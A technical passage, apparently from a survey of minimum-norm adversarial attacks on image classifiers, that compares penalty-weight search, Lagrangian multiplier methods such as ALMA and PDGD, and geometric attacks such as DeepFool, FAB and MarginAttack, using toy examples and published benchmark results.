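The best measurements of this loss come from *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, which introduces DDN, a rival attack that needs no penalty weight. The paper reports results for Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack on 1,000 images per dataset under three settings: nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps, four rounds of 25, and a single round of 100 at a fixed weight. The two short versions use the best combination found for each dataset after trying five learning rates and seven weights, so a user who picks a fixed weight without tuning should expect worse results.

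The results for untargeted attacks were as follows. Gradient counts are averages per image, and times are for all 1,000 images on one graphics card.

| Dataset | Rounds × steps | Success | Mean l2 | Median l2 | Gradients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 × 25 | 100% | 1.74 | 1.74 | 100 | 1.7 s |
| MNIST | 1 × 100 | 99.4% | 1.59 | 1.64 | 100 | 1.7 s |
| MNIST | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 1.40 | 1.41 | 54,007 | 14 min |
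| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 25 | 100% | 0.192 | 0.154 | 60 | 3.0 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 × 100 | 99.8% | 0.173 | 0.162 | 91 | 4.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.154 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 30 min |
| ImageNet | 4 × 25 | 100% | 1.58 | 1.34 | 63 | 6 min |
| ImageNet | 1 × 100 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 48 | 5 min |
| ImageNet | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 21,309 | 35 h |

On the two small datasets, one tuned round of 100 steps gives mean distances 12% to 14% larger than the full search, while using less than 1% of the gradients. That may be good enough for a rough comparison. On ImageNet, the same single round more than doubles the mean distance, and four rounds of 25 steps more than triple it. The short ImageNet runs stopped early, after an average of 48 and 63 of the 100 gradients allowed. In rounds this short, the progress check after each tenth of a round compares points only a few steps apart, so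 it may have ended some runs that were still improving. The ImageNet rows may therefore overstate how much a smaller budget increases the distance.

A fixed weight does much worse on difficult targets. In attacks on the hardest wrong class for each MNIST image, the single round succeeded on only 31.7% of images, four short rounds on 69.9%, and the full search on 100%. The single round and the four short rounds succeeded on 95.8% and 98.7% of images on CIFAR-10, and on 66.2% and 80.6% on ImageNet. Splitting the same 100 steps among four weights thus succeeds on many images that one weight misses, but leaves fewer steps to shrink each perturbation. The mean distances on the hardest MNIST targets, 2.61 for the single round and 5.01 for the four, cover only the successes, so they don't reflect this difference in success rate.

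Even the full search overestimates the minimum distance, and by more on a defended model. The same MNIST images were also attacked with DDN and with DeepFool, an older attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear. Keeping the shortest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image lowered the mean distance from 1.396 to 1.378 on the ordinary network, or about 1%, and from 2.08 to 1.69 on a publicly released network with adversarial training. The full search had therefore overestimated the mean distance on the adversarially trained network by at least 23%. At an l2 budget of 1.5, that network's accuracy was 73.0% under the full search alone and 67.3% under the three attacks combined. The experiment does not separate a poor choice of weight from other causes, such as local minima.

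### A size weight without gradients

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, August 2026) varies a similar weight in attacks that use no gradients. The attacker sees only the model's output probabilities and searches with evolutionary algorithms and similar methods, which keep a population of 500 candidate perturbations and recombine or mutate them for up to 500 rounds. The attacker maximizes the cross-entropy on the true class minus α times the squared l2 norm of the perturbation. Because α multiplies the size term, a large α corresponds to a small c. No pixel may change by more than a preset ε.

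These are the success rates of three of the seven methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2:

| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 57% | 97% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Grey Wolf Optimizer | 10% | 62% | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| INFO | 53% | 53% | 55% | 55% | 52% |

A small penalty on size raised the success rate of most methods. With α = 0 the objective rewards only misclassification, so a penalty could only lower a perfect optimiser's success rate. The improvement must therefore come from how the methods search. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0, every successful run recorded its first success at a count of 1, which suggests that the successes came from the random starting population and that the search added none.

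Raising the weight α from 0.1 to 100 also had little effect on size, shortening the genetic algorithm's successful perturbations by only about 10%. At α = 0.1 their average l2 length was about 6, roughly 40 times the length found by Carlini and Wagner's full search on a different CIFAR-10 model. The study's methods start from large random perturbations, so they can succeed even when the size penalty dominates the objective. A gradient attack that starts at the original image would stay near it at such a weight. The study shows that a badly chosen weight hurts other kinds of search too, but its best values of α don't indicate which c to use in a white-box attack.

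### Signs of a badly set search

A minimum-norm attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so it should succeed on practically every image, because the box contains plenty of images that the model assigns to other classes. A success rate below 100% therefore points to a failure of the attack. For example, the attack with a fixed weight sometimes failed on MNIST's hardest targets, but a longer search on the same model never did. If a higher starting weight and more rounds don't help, the surrogate's gradient may have vanished, as cross-entropy's does on distilled networks.

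The final bounds on c are worth recording for every image. If the upper bound is still infinite, or at its initial ceiling, none of the weights tried succeeded. If the lower bound is still 0, all of them succeeded, and a smaller weight might have given a shorter perturbation. In either case, the search ran out of rounds before it bracketed the threshold. The search in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* also stops when c passes an upper limit, so a failure may mean only that the limit was too low.

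Another check is to repeat the attack on a sample of images with a starting weight 10 times larger and 10 times smaller. The distances should barely change if the search has enough rounds. With five rounds in the toy case, a search that starts at 0.01 ends with the threshold between 0.1 and 0.325, while one that starts at 100 only gets down to a weight of 6.25. Both searches succeed, but on a network with a curved boundary they could return quite different distances.

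## Adjusting the penalty weight during the attack

The search in the previous section restarts from the original image for each new weight. An attack can instead adjust the weight within a single run, raising it while the model gives the right label and lowering it once the label is wrong.

### The weight as a dual variable

Optimisation theory has a standard way to set this up. Write m(δ) for the margin. The Lagrangian of the minimum-norm problem is

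L(δ, c) = ‖δ‖² + c·m(δ), with c ≥ 0.

The attack changes δ to lower L and changes c to raise it. If the margin is positive, increasing c raises L without limit, so a correctly classified image cannot be the solution. If the margin is negative, L is largest at c = 0, where only the size term remains. Finding the δ that minimises the maximum of L over c is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem. A weight adjusted this way is called a dual variable, or multiplier.

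Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, write out the simplest algorithm, which alternates two steps. The first changes the weight to

c ← max(0, c + η·m(δ)),

where η is the update rate, and the second takes an ordinary gradient step on δ with the new c. With η = 0, this is the fixed-weight penalty attack. The network's forward pass already supplies the margin, so updating the weight costs no extra queries.

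The rule must use the margin rather than the hinge, because the hinge is never negative and so could raise the weight but never lower it.

In the toy case, the margin at length r along the best direction is 2 − 5r. A gradient step of size 0.1 changes r to r − 0.1(2r − 5c), which is 0.8r + 0.5c. Starting from r = 0 and c = 0 with η = 0.1, the first four updates are:

| Update | Margin before | New weight c | New length r |
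|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.35 | 0.08 + 0.175 = 0.255 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.35 + 0.0725 = 0.4225 | 0.204 + 0.211 = 0.415 |
| 4 | −0.076 | 0.4225 − 0.0076 = 0.415 | 0.332 + 0.207 = 0.540 |

The third update already produces a misclassified point, with a perturbation of length 0.415. The length then rises to 0.605 at the sixth update, falls below 0.4 at the ninth, and crosses the boundary again at the fifteenth, at 0.403. Each swing past the boundary is about half the size of the one before. The weight settles at 0.16, the threshold that the bisection search took several complete runs to approach.

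### Why the updates can oscillate

The weight overshoots because it accumulates the margins from earlier updates. When the image crosses the boundary at the third update, the weight is 0.42, more than two and a half times what it should be, and it takes four more updates to fall below 0.16. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes oscillation in its own problem to the same effect, which it calls "delayed dual response".

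In the toy run, the swings fade because the gradient of the squared norm grows with the perturbation. The gradient of the plain l2 norm has constant size, and when the same run uses that norm, the perturbation's length ends up swinging between about 0.2 and 0.6 indefinitely.

On a non-convex problem the swings can grow. Suppose the margin along the best direction is 2 − 31.25r³, which is nearly flat around the original image and steep near the boundary. The boundary is still at 0.4, and the weight that balances the slopes of the two terms there is 0.8/15, or 0.053. At this weight the Lagrangian has a maximum at 0.4 rather than a minimum. Its value is 0.152 at length 0.3, 0.160 at 0.4 and 0.148 at 0.5. Descent therefore moves away from the solution on either side, and the weight changes too late to correct it. With alternating updates, the swings around the solution grow at any update rate.

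Ramirez and colleagues give a similar example, which is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. For any fixed weight below 1 the minimiser is π/2, which violates the constraint. For any weight above 1 it is 0, which satisfies the constraint by more than necessary. (They exempt classical penalties on the violation, such as the hinge. In the cubic example, a fixed hinge weight above 0.08 does have the right global minimiser.)

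*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) explains the difficulty by treating the optimization as a game in which one player chooses the solution and the other chooses the weights. On a convex problem, under mild conditions, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. A non-convex problem may have no equilibrium for the updates to converge to.

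The usual remedy is to set the weight from the current margin as well as the accumulated past margins. If the attack uses c + κm in place of c, the added gradient term is κm times the margin's gradient, which is the gradient of κm²/2. In the cubic example, any κ above about 0.009 turns the peak into a valley. Ramirez and colleagues use a correction of this type, a proportional-integral controller, and with enough damping it solves their example correctly at every constraint level they tested. Adding κm²/2 to the Lagrangian gives an augmented Lagrangian.

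### ALMA

Rony and colleagues built the first attack of this kind that they knew of, and named it ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks). Its constraint is DLR⁺ < 0, the rescaled margin from the second section. Write y for the value of DLR⁺ and D for the distance to be minimised. ALMA minimises D + P(y, ρ, μ), where μ is the multiplier, ρ sets how sharply the penalty bends, and

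P = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 if y ≥ 0,

P = μy/(1 − ρy) if y < 0.

The weight on the constraint's gradient is the slope of P with respect to y:

P′ = μ + 2μρy + ρ²y²/2 if y ≥ 0,

P′ = μ/(1 − ρy)² if y < 0.

At the decision boundary, the slope of the penalty is μ. The slope is above μ while the model still classifies the image correctly, and it falls towards zero as the image moves further into the wrong class.

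A textbook augmented Lagrangian method minimises this function almost fully, sets μ to the slope at the result, and repeats. If the constraint has not improved enough, it also multiplies ρ by a factor between 2 and 100. Rony and colleagues found this too slow for attacks that run for only a few hundred steps, and deciding when each minimisation has gone far enough is itself hard. They therefore update μ at every step:

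1. Run the image through the network and compute y.
2. Replace μ with αμ + (1 − α)P′(y, ρ, μ), and keep it between 10⁻⁶ and 10¹².
3. Take a gradient step on D + P(y, ρ, μ) and clip the pixels to the valid range.
4. Every 10 steps, multiply ρ by 1.2 if the run has not yet found a misclassified image and y has not fallen by at least 5% since the last check.
5. After the last step, return the misclassified image with the smallest D.

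Both μ and ρ start at 1, and the attack starts from the original image. If y is 0.5 at the first step, the slope is 1 + 1 + 0.125 = 2.125. With α = 0.9, μ becomes 0.9 + 0.2125 = 1.11, and with α = 0.5, it becomes 1.56.

The averaging in the second step prevents spikes in μ. Without it, μ jumps whenever the image is classified correctly again, the penalty then dominates, and the perturbation grows. Rony and colleagues show this on one MNIST digit, where the final l2 distance was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with α = 0.9.

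The attack uses this penalty function because its slope is steep. A more common penalty function did better in an earlier comparison on general non-convex problems, but in the attack it raised μ too slowly. The fourth rule then raised ρ, which helps the attack find a misclassified image but leaves that image farther from the original.

The distances that ALMA minimises have very different scales, so it sets the step size separately for each image. It chooses the initial step size so that a step along the constraint's gradient would give a distance D equal to a chosen ε. The step size stays constant until the attack first succeeds, then decays exponentially to a hundredth of its initial value. ALMA uses RMSProp with momentum, which scales each coordinate's step in the same way as Adam. RMSProp normally starts its running average of squared gradients at 0, which would make the first step very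 large, so ALMA starts it at 1.

Nothing in this procedure depends on D being a norm. Rony and colleagues used it with l1, l2 and three measures of visible difference:

- CIEDE2000 is a formula for the perceived difference between two colours. Below 1 the difference is imperceptible, and from 2 upwards a person sees it at a glance. ALMA combines the values for all the pixels into one distance for the image.
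- LPIPS compares the internal features that another network, here AlexNet, computes for the two images.
- SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images, so the attack minimises 1 − SSIM.

### What ALMA found

The experiments covered four MNIST models on the whole test set, and three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models on 1,000 images each. Each dataset had one ordinary model, and the rest were defended. The table compares ALMA with attacks that search for the penalty weight: Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack with nine rounds of 10,000 steps, and EAD for l1 and versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack for CIEDE2000 and LPIPS, all with nine rounds of 1,000 steps. Each entry is the geometric mean of the models' median distances. ALMA uses one backward pass per step.

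| Distance | Dataset | Penalty search | Its backward passes | ALMA, 100 steps | ALMA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | MNIST | undefined | 85,907 | 2.38 | 1.61 |
| l2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 78,079 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| l2 | ImageNet | 0.57 | 67,476 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| l1 | MNIST | 19.19 | 2,516 | 11.45 | 7.16 |
| l1 | CIFAR-10 | 5.44 | 2,146 | 4.31 | 3.69 |
| l1 | ImageNet | 12.83 | 1,883 | 19.79 | 12.10 |
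| CIEDE2000 | CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 6,726 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| CIEDE2000 | ImageNet | 1.39 | 5,632 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| LPIPS | CIFAR-10 | 0.0047 | 6,655 | 0.0247 | 0.0060 |
| LPIPS | ImageNet | 0.0207 | 4,944 | 0.0159 | 0.0113 |

With 1,000 steps, ALMA beat the penalty search in every row where both have a median, except LPIPS on CIFAR-10. For l2, it used less than 2% as many gradients as the penalty search.

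The missing MNIST entry comes from a single model trained with certified bounds (CROWN-IBP). Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 2.6% of the images tested on this model, whereas ALMA succeeded on all of them. On the other three models, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded at least 99.5% of the time, so the 40% average success rate that Rony and colleagues report for it on MNIST doesn't mean it was generally weak.

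Averaging also hides cases where ALMA did worse. With 1,000 steps, ALMA's median LPIPS distances on the two defended CIFAR-10 models were 0.0101 and 0.0182, while the penalty search's were 0.0050 and 0.0064. ALMA's good result on the ordinary model brings its average close to the search's. Someone comparing defended models in LPIPS would get distances two to three times too large from ALMA with this many steps.

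Attacks without a penalty weight, the subject of the next section, were harder to beat. With 1,000 steps in l1 on ImageNet, the attack of Pintor and colleagues had a median distance of 7.58, against ALMA's 12.10. It failed on 6% of images while ALMA never failed, which Rony and colleagues present as a trade-off for the smaller distance. But they read the median off the curve of accuracy against budget, where failures count as images the attack did not fool, so the lower median is a real advantage on typical images.

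### Two players with different constraints

Matyasko and Chau start from the same Lagrangian but drop the requirement that both steps use the same function. Their primal-dual gradient descent attack (PDGD) changes the perturbation to lower

λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂·log(1 + exp(m(δ))),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive and sum to 1, so that λ₂/λ₁ plays the part of c. The second term is a smooth surrogate, the logistic loss of the margin. The weights don't respond to that loss. They respond to the label, so that λ₂ rises while the model is right and falls once it is wrong.

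The idea comes from Cotter and colleagues, who call this pair of objectives a proxy-Lagrangian. They wanted to train classifiers under constraints on counts, such as a minimum share of positive predictions for a minority group. Like the misclassification constraint, these counts change in jumps and are flat in between. Cotter and colleagues noticed that only one player has to differentiate the constraint. The other player updates the weights, and the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to a weight is the value of the constraint it multiplies, so a yes-or-no answer is enough to update the weight.

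Adjusting the weight by the predicted label instead of the loss matters more for the logistic loss than it would for the margin. The logistic loss is 0.69 at the boundary and never reaches zero, so a weight that responded to it would keep rising after the attack had succeeded. In the toy case with this loss, the minimiser lies on the boundary at only one weight, c = 0.4 for the plain l2 norm. Using the label, the attack raises c when the minimiser falls short of the boundary and lowers it when the minimiser lies beyond, which moves c toward 0.4.

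The published formula for the weight's objective multiplies λ₂ by an indicator of misclassification. As printed, it would raise the weight after a success and could never lower it, because the indicator is always 0 or 1. The paper's text describes the rule given here, so the indicator should presumably be replaced by +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one.

Each update multiplies the weights by a positive factor, which keeps them positive. With the update rate of 0.1 that Matyasko and Chau use and a signal of ±1, c grows by about 10.5% per step while the label is right and shrinks by about 9.5% per step once it is wrong. The signal stays the same size near the boundary, whereas the margin would shrink, so the weight can't settle while the update rate is constant. PDGD therefore lowers the rate steadily to a tenth of its initial value over the run and smooths the weight with a moving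 average.

### What the second constraint costs in theory

The two players now optimise different functions, so one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. Cotter and colleagues point out that finding an equilibrium of such a game is computationally intractable in general, even when each player has finitely many options. They instead prove a weaker result, that if both players keep their regret low, the solutions visited during the run are, on average, nearly optimal and nearly satisfy the original constraint.

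Regret here means how much better a player could have done in hindsight. The player who chooses the solution is compared with the best single choice. The player who sets the weights has to meet a stricter standard, swap regret, which measures how much replacing every use of one choice with another would have helped.

This guarantee is of little use to an attacker because it applies to a random draw from many solutions. Cotter and colleagues show how to reduce these to at most two when there is one constraint. Choosing at random between two models can work for classification, but an attacker needs a single misclassified image, and two solutions can satisfy a constraint on average even if one of them violates it. PDGD also doesn't meet the guarantee's conditions. Matyasko and Chau say that their weight update minimises swap regret, but it is an ordinary gradient step, and the standard guarantee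 for such steps covers only the weaker kind of regret. There is also no guarantee that Adam achieves low regret on a deep network.

PDGD stores the closest misclassified image it finds, as other attacks do, so any result it returns is a valid adversarial example. How close that image is to the true minimum is an empirical question.

### The proximal step

PDGD needs the gradient of the norm, which is useless for l0 and works badly for l1 and l∞. The second version of the attack, primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD), therefore leaves the norm out of the gradient. It first takes a gradient step of size t on the logistic loss alone, which leads to some perturbation v. It then replaces v with the u that minimises

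s‖u‖ + ½‖u − v‖₂², where s = t·λ₁/λ₂.

This is the proximal step. It looks for a perturbation that is smaller in the chosen norm but still near v, and the current weights decide how much smaller. The minimiser has a simple form for each norm. Take v = (0.24, 0.32) and s = 0.04:

| Norm | What the step does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | shortens the whole vector by s | (0.216, 0.288) |
| l1 | moves every coordinate towards zero by s | (0.20, 0.28) |
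| l∞ | lowers the largest changes to a common cap, removing s in total | (0.24, 0.28) |
| l0 | zeroes every coordinate no larger than √(2s), here 0.283 | (0, 0.32) |

When minimising the l0 norm on colour images, the attack treats a pixel's three channels as a group and restores them only if the largest change among them is below the threshold. EAD's shrinkage step is the l1 version with a fixed threshold, whereas PDPGD's threshold changes with the weights during the run.

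The step takes little computation compared with a pass through the network. On convex problems, the method's error after T steps also shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for methods that follow a subgradient of the non-smooth norm directly.

### What the primal-dual attacks found

Matyasko and Chau tested three models on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet (a version with fewer, broader classes), using 1,000 images per dataset. One model had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training in l∞ and l2. A run has 500 steps and starts from a random perturbation. The attack repeats this 10 or 100 times on the two small datasets and 1 or 10 times on Restricted ImageNet, then refines the best result for another 500 steps. These are average l2 distances, with the time for 1,000 images:

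| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary | l∞-trained | l2-trained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 1.01 | 2.08 | 2.34 | 3,758 s |
| MNIST | DDN | 1.00 | 1.71 | 2.29 | 254 s |
| MNIST | Primal-dual, 10 restarts | 0.98 | 1.11 | 2.20 | 122 s |
| MNIST | Primal-dual, 100 restarts | 0.98 | 1.06 | 2.18 | 965 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 0.213 | 0.728 | 0.712 | 15,230 s |
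| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 0.211 | 0.751 | 0.738 | 165 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Primal-dual, 10 restarts | 0.204 | 0.699 | 0.685 | 1,157 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Primal-dual, 100 restarts | 0.202 | 0.695 | 0.682 | 10,054 s |

With 10 restarts, the primal-dual attack found shorter perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's full search on all six models, in less than a tenth of the time. The largest gain was on the l∞-trained MNIST model, where the search had overestimated the distance by nearly a factor of two. Compared with DDN on CIFAR-10, the primal-dual attack found perturbations that were 3% to 7% shorter but took seven times as long.

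The gains were larger in l1 and l0. On the l∞-trained MNIST model, the primal-dual attack's average l1 distance was 2.59 with 10 restarts, compared with 6.73 for EAD. With the larger number of restarts, the primal-dual attack had the smallest average distance in 35 of the 36 combinations of norm, dataset and model. The exception was l1 on the l∞-trained Restricted ImageNet model, where its average distance was 47.9 and EAD's was 40.4.

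Restarts, which the Carlini and Wagner, EAD and DDN attacks did not use, explain part of this lead but probably not most of it. On the ordinary MNIST model at an l∞ budget of 0.07, accuracy was 39.4% after one primal-dual run and 37.9% after 100. A fixed-budget projected-gradient attack needed 100 restarts to reach 39.7%. No experiment runs the primal-dual attack with a fixed penalty weight, so the results don't show how much the weight updates alone contribute.

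### What is left to tune

Rony and colleagues say that augmented Lagrangian methods completely avoid heuristics for the penalty weight. That is fair as far as the weight itself goes, since nobody has to choose its final value or search for it. But the rules that update it have settings of their own:

| Setting | ALMA | PDGD and PDPGD |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weight | μ = 1, ρ = 1 | 0.1 |
| Weight updates | α = 0.5 for 100 steps, 0.9 for 1,000; ρ grows by 1.2 | rate 0.1, falling to 0.01; moving average |
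| First image step | sized by an ε for each distance | 1, 0.1 or 0.01, whichever works best |
| Step schedule | constant until the first success, then down to 1/100 | exponential decay to 1/100 |

A poor initial weight should do little harm in a 500-step primal-dual run, because the weight grows tenfold in about 23 steps at 10.5% per step. ALMA's multiplier can be slower to come down. With α = 0.9 and ρ = 1, it would take about 80 steps to fall from 1 to 0.01 at y = −0.5, but over 2,000 steps near the boundary at y = −0.01, where it loses only 0.2% per step. A starting value of 1 is also much larger relative to LPIPS distances, which are around 0.01, than to l1 distances, which are around 10. This may partly explain ALMA's weak LPIPS results on defended models, but neither paper varies the initial weight.

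ALMA seems to tolerate a poor choice of ε. Rony and colleagues advise setting ε to about a tenth of the expected distance, which requires a rough idea of that distance in advance. They used ε = 0.1 for every model in l2, even though median distances ranged from 0.09 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model to 2.59 on a defended MNIST model, so the first step was sometimes as long as the whole perturbation should have been. With 1,000 steps, ALMA still did about as well as the best rival attacks on both models.

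The attack is much less tolerant of a small step budget, especially on defended models. Cutting the budget from 1,000 steps to 100 raised the median l2 distance from 1.32 to 1.38 on the ordinary MNIST model and from 1.26 to 4.96 on the CROWN-IBP model. Rony and colleagues advise against small budgets.

Matyasko and Chau did tune the step size for the image. They chose among the three values separately for each model and dataset, using a single run, and they don't report how much worse the other two were. They also searched over some settings of DDN but ran Carlini and Wagner's attack at one fixed learning rate, which may have helped their own attack in that comparison.

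Evidence from outside image attacks is mixed on how sensitive multiplier methods are to their update rate. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Their multiplier method reached that level at update rates spanning several orders of magnitude, while no fixed weight on the same grid did. They argue that a badly chosen weight changes the problem being solved, while a badly chosen update rate only makes the solution worse. *RedRFT* (2025), which trains a language model to write attack prompts while limiting gibberish, found that a plain multiplier update depended heavily on its learning rate.

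More elaborate versions have more settings. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), a later augmented-Lagrangian attack with a separate multiplier for each of several constraints, requires a learning rate, a growth factor for the penalty, how often to apply that factor, and an upper bound on the penalty. The printed update takes the maximum of the upper bound and the increased penalty, which would push the penalty to the bound at the first increase, so the intended operation must be the minimum.

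An attacker applying one of these attacks to a new kind of model can check the settings by recording the penalty weight at every step on a few images. If the weight is still rising when the run ends, the attack needs more steps or a higher update rate. If the weight keeps oscillating and the swings don't shrink, the update rate is too high or the smoothing is too weak. If the weight falls throughout the run, it probably started too high, and a lower starting value may give a smaller perturbation.

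## Attacks that need no penalty weight

The attacks in this section still use the margin or another differentiable surrogate, but they don't weigh it against the perturbation's size. DeepFool, FAB and MarginAttack replace the network with a linear approximation, for which the closest boundary point has a formula. DDN, FMN and APGD-min keep the perturbation within a radius and change that radius during the run. An attacker can also repeat a fixed-budget attack at different radii.

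### DeepFool's linear step

If the attacker adds a small perturbation r to the current image, the margin m changes by about ∇m·r. The linear approximation therefore reaches the boundary when

m + ∇m·r = 0.

The product ∇m·r can't exceed ‖∇m‖‖r‖ in magnitude, so r must have length at least m/‖∇m‖. The shortest solution has exactly this length and points directly against the gradient:

r = −(m/‖∇m‖²)∇m.

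*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds an attack from this step. In the toy case, m = 2 and ∇m = (−3, −4), so r = (2/25) × (3, 4) = (0.24, 0.32), which reaches the closest boundary point. Multiplying the logits by 10 does not change r, because m and ‖∇m‖ grow by the same factor. The step ends on the boundary, where the classes tie, so DeepFool multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

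With several classes, DeepFool computes a margin and gradient for each wrong class and steps towards the one with the smallest m/‖∇m‖. In the three-class toy example, the two wrong classes have equal scores at the original input, but their boundaries are 0.4 and 0.5 away, so DeepFool steps towards the closer one. For other norms, it divides the margin by the dual norm of the gradient.

The linear approximation is wrong on a real network, so DeepFool repeats the step from each new point until the label changes. It then stops without checking whether a closer boundary point exists. Each later step also aims for the boundary point nearest the current image rather than the original. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the method greedy and say it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

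The error can be large, as in the curved example from the section on finding the weight, where the margin is 1 − 0.5a − b − 4a². DeepFool's first step goes to (0.4, 0.8), where the margin is −0.64, so the attack stops with a perturbation of length 0.89. The closest boundary point is near (0.41, 0.11), at distance 0.43.

Flat regions cause even larger errors. Suppose the margin along the best direction is 2 − 31.25r³, as in the previous section, and the attack starts at r = 0.1. The margin there is 1.97 and its slope is only 0.94, so the step has length 2.1 and ends at r = 2.2, far past the boundary at r = 0.4.

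In their main experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image. On four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's average ratio was 4% to 23% smaller than that of Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack. On one MNIST network, DeepFool averaged 0.20 and took 0.11 seconds per image, while the L-BFGS attack averaged 0.25 and took more than 4 seconds.

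DeepFool is less effective against defended models. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* tested it on an adversarially trained MNIST network. At an l2 budget of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 67.3% under three attacks combined, but appeared to be 93.1% under DeepFool alone.

### FAB's bias towards the original image

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, an attack that keeps the linear approximation but adds a pull towards the original image at each iteration.

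1. Linearise the margins around the current image and choose the wrong class with the closest linear boundary.
2. Find the point p on this boundary nearest the current image, and the point q on the same boundary nearest the original image. Both must lie in the box.
3. Move to (1 − α)p + αq, or slightly beyond it to help cross the true boundary.
4. If the new point is misclassified, store it if it is the closest so far, then move 10% of the way back to the original image.

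The weight α is the current image's distance to the linear boundary, divided by the sum of that distance and the original image's distance to it. A preset maximum, such as 0.1, limits α. α is small near the boundary because the linear approximation is accurate around the current image but may be poor around the original.

In the curved example, FAB's first iteration gives the same point as DeepFool, (0.4, 0.8), and the attack then steps back to (0.36, 0.72). The tangent line at that point gives q = (0.41, 0.12), close to the best answer, but α is at most 0.1, so FAB approaches it gradually. Without the extra movement in step 3, the first four iterations give misclassified perturbations of length 0.89, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57.

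After the last iteration, FAB interpolates three times along the line between its best result and the original image to get closer to the boundary. The printed formula for this step has a sign error. Suppose the wrong class leads by 0.5 at the adversarial image and trails by 2 at the original. Linear interpolation should move the image 0.5/2.5, or a fifth, of the way back to the original. The printed denominator adds −2 to 0.5 instead of subtracting it, so the formula would move the image away from the original.

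Croce and Hein prove that rescaling or shifting the logits doesn't change FAB's output. They also found that adding FAB's pull towards the original image to DeepFool made the attack stronger on an l∞-trained MNIST model, even without the backward step.

Each iteration of FAB requires more computation than the two forward passes and one backward pass that Croce and Hein count, because choosing the closest class requires a gradient for every class. Pintor and colleagues point out that this makes FAB scale poorly to problems with many classes. In their l2 tests on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, FAB took 84 to 109 milliseconds per query, and FMN took 25 to 30.

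### MarginAttack and its convergence result

*An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* handles the two goals in alternating moves. The restoration move is DeepFool's step towards the boundary, which may be shortened. The projection move then reduces the distance to the original image. In l2, it removes any component that would change the margin, so the image moves along the tangent to the current margin contour. In l∞, it instead reduces the norm by a chosen fraction.

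In the curved example, restoration again leads to (0.4, 0.8). If the projection move then goes all the way to the point on the tangent closest to the original input, it ends at (0.57, 0.16). The next restoration move ends at (0.43, 0.13), where the perturbed input is misclassified and the perturbation has length 0.45, about 5% above the minimum. A smaller projection step would take longer.

MarginAttack provably converges to a locally closest boundary point x*, but the theorem has nine assumptions. The most important are:

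- at some step the attack enters a neighbourhood of x* that contains no other equally good solution;
- the margin has a gradient at x*, and the direction of the restoration move changes continuously there;
- throughout the neighbourhood, the gradient's length stays between two positive limits;
- the boundary doesn't curve back around the original image more sharply than a ball centred on it would;
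- the projection steps shrink at a suitable rate.

The gradient may be discontinuous elsewhere in the neighbourhood, as it is in ReLU networks, but not at x*. The theorem also assumes that the attack has reached the right neighbourhood, which is the hard part of a non-convex problem. It therefore supports using the method to refine a solution but doesn't show that the solution is the global minimum.

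The main l2 experiment measured how often each attack found a perturbation within a given size. This table shows one of the four sizes tested per dataset, converted to pixel values between 0 and 1, with the time for one batch of images in brackets:

| Dataset and l2 size | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | MarginAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.73 | 69.9% (1.1 s) | 86.0% (16 s) | 88.4% (3.0 s) |
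| CIFAR-10, 0.098 | 52.6% (21 s) | 71.8% (350 s) | 73.9% (51 s) |
| ImageNet, 0.196 | 66.3% (44 s) | 71.0% (872 s) | 74.9% (249 s) |

The Carlini and Wagner attack used ten rounds on the two small datasets and five on ImageNet. The running times come from shorter runs than the success rates. For the success rates, each Carlini and Wagner round had 2,000 steps, while MarginAttack had 200 moves, with ten random starts on the small datasets. For the times, every attack had 200 steps per round or run, and MarginAttack had one start. MarginAttack took 2.4 to 5.6 times as long as DeepFool, although the paper describes their running times as comparable.

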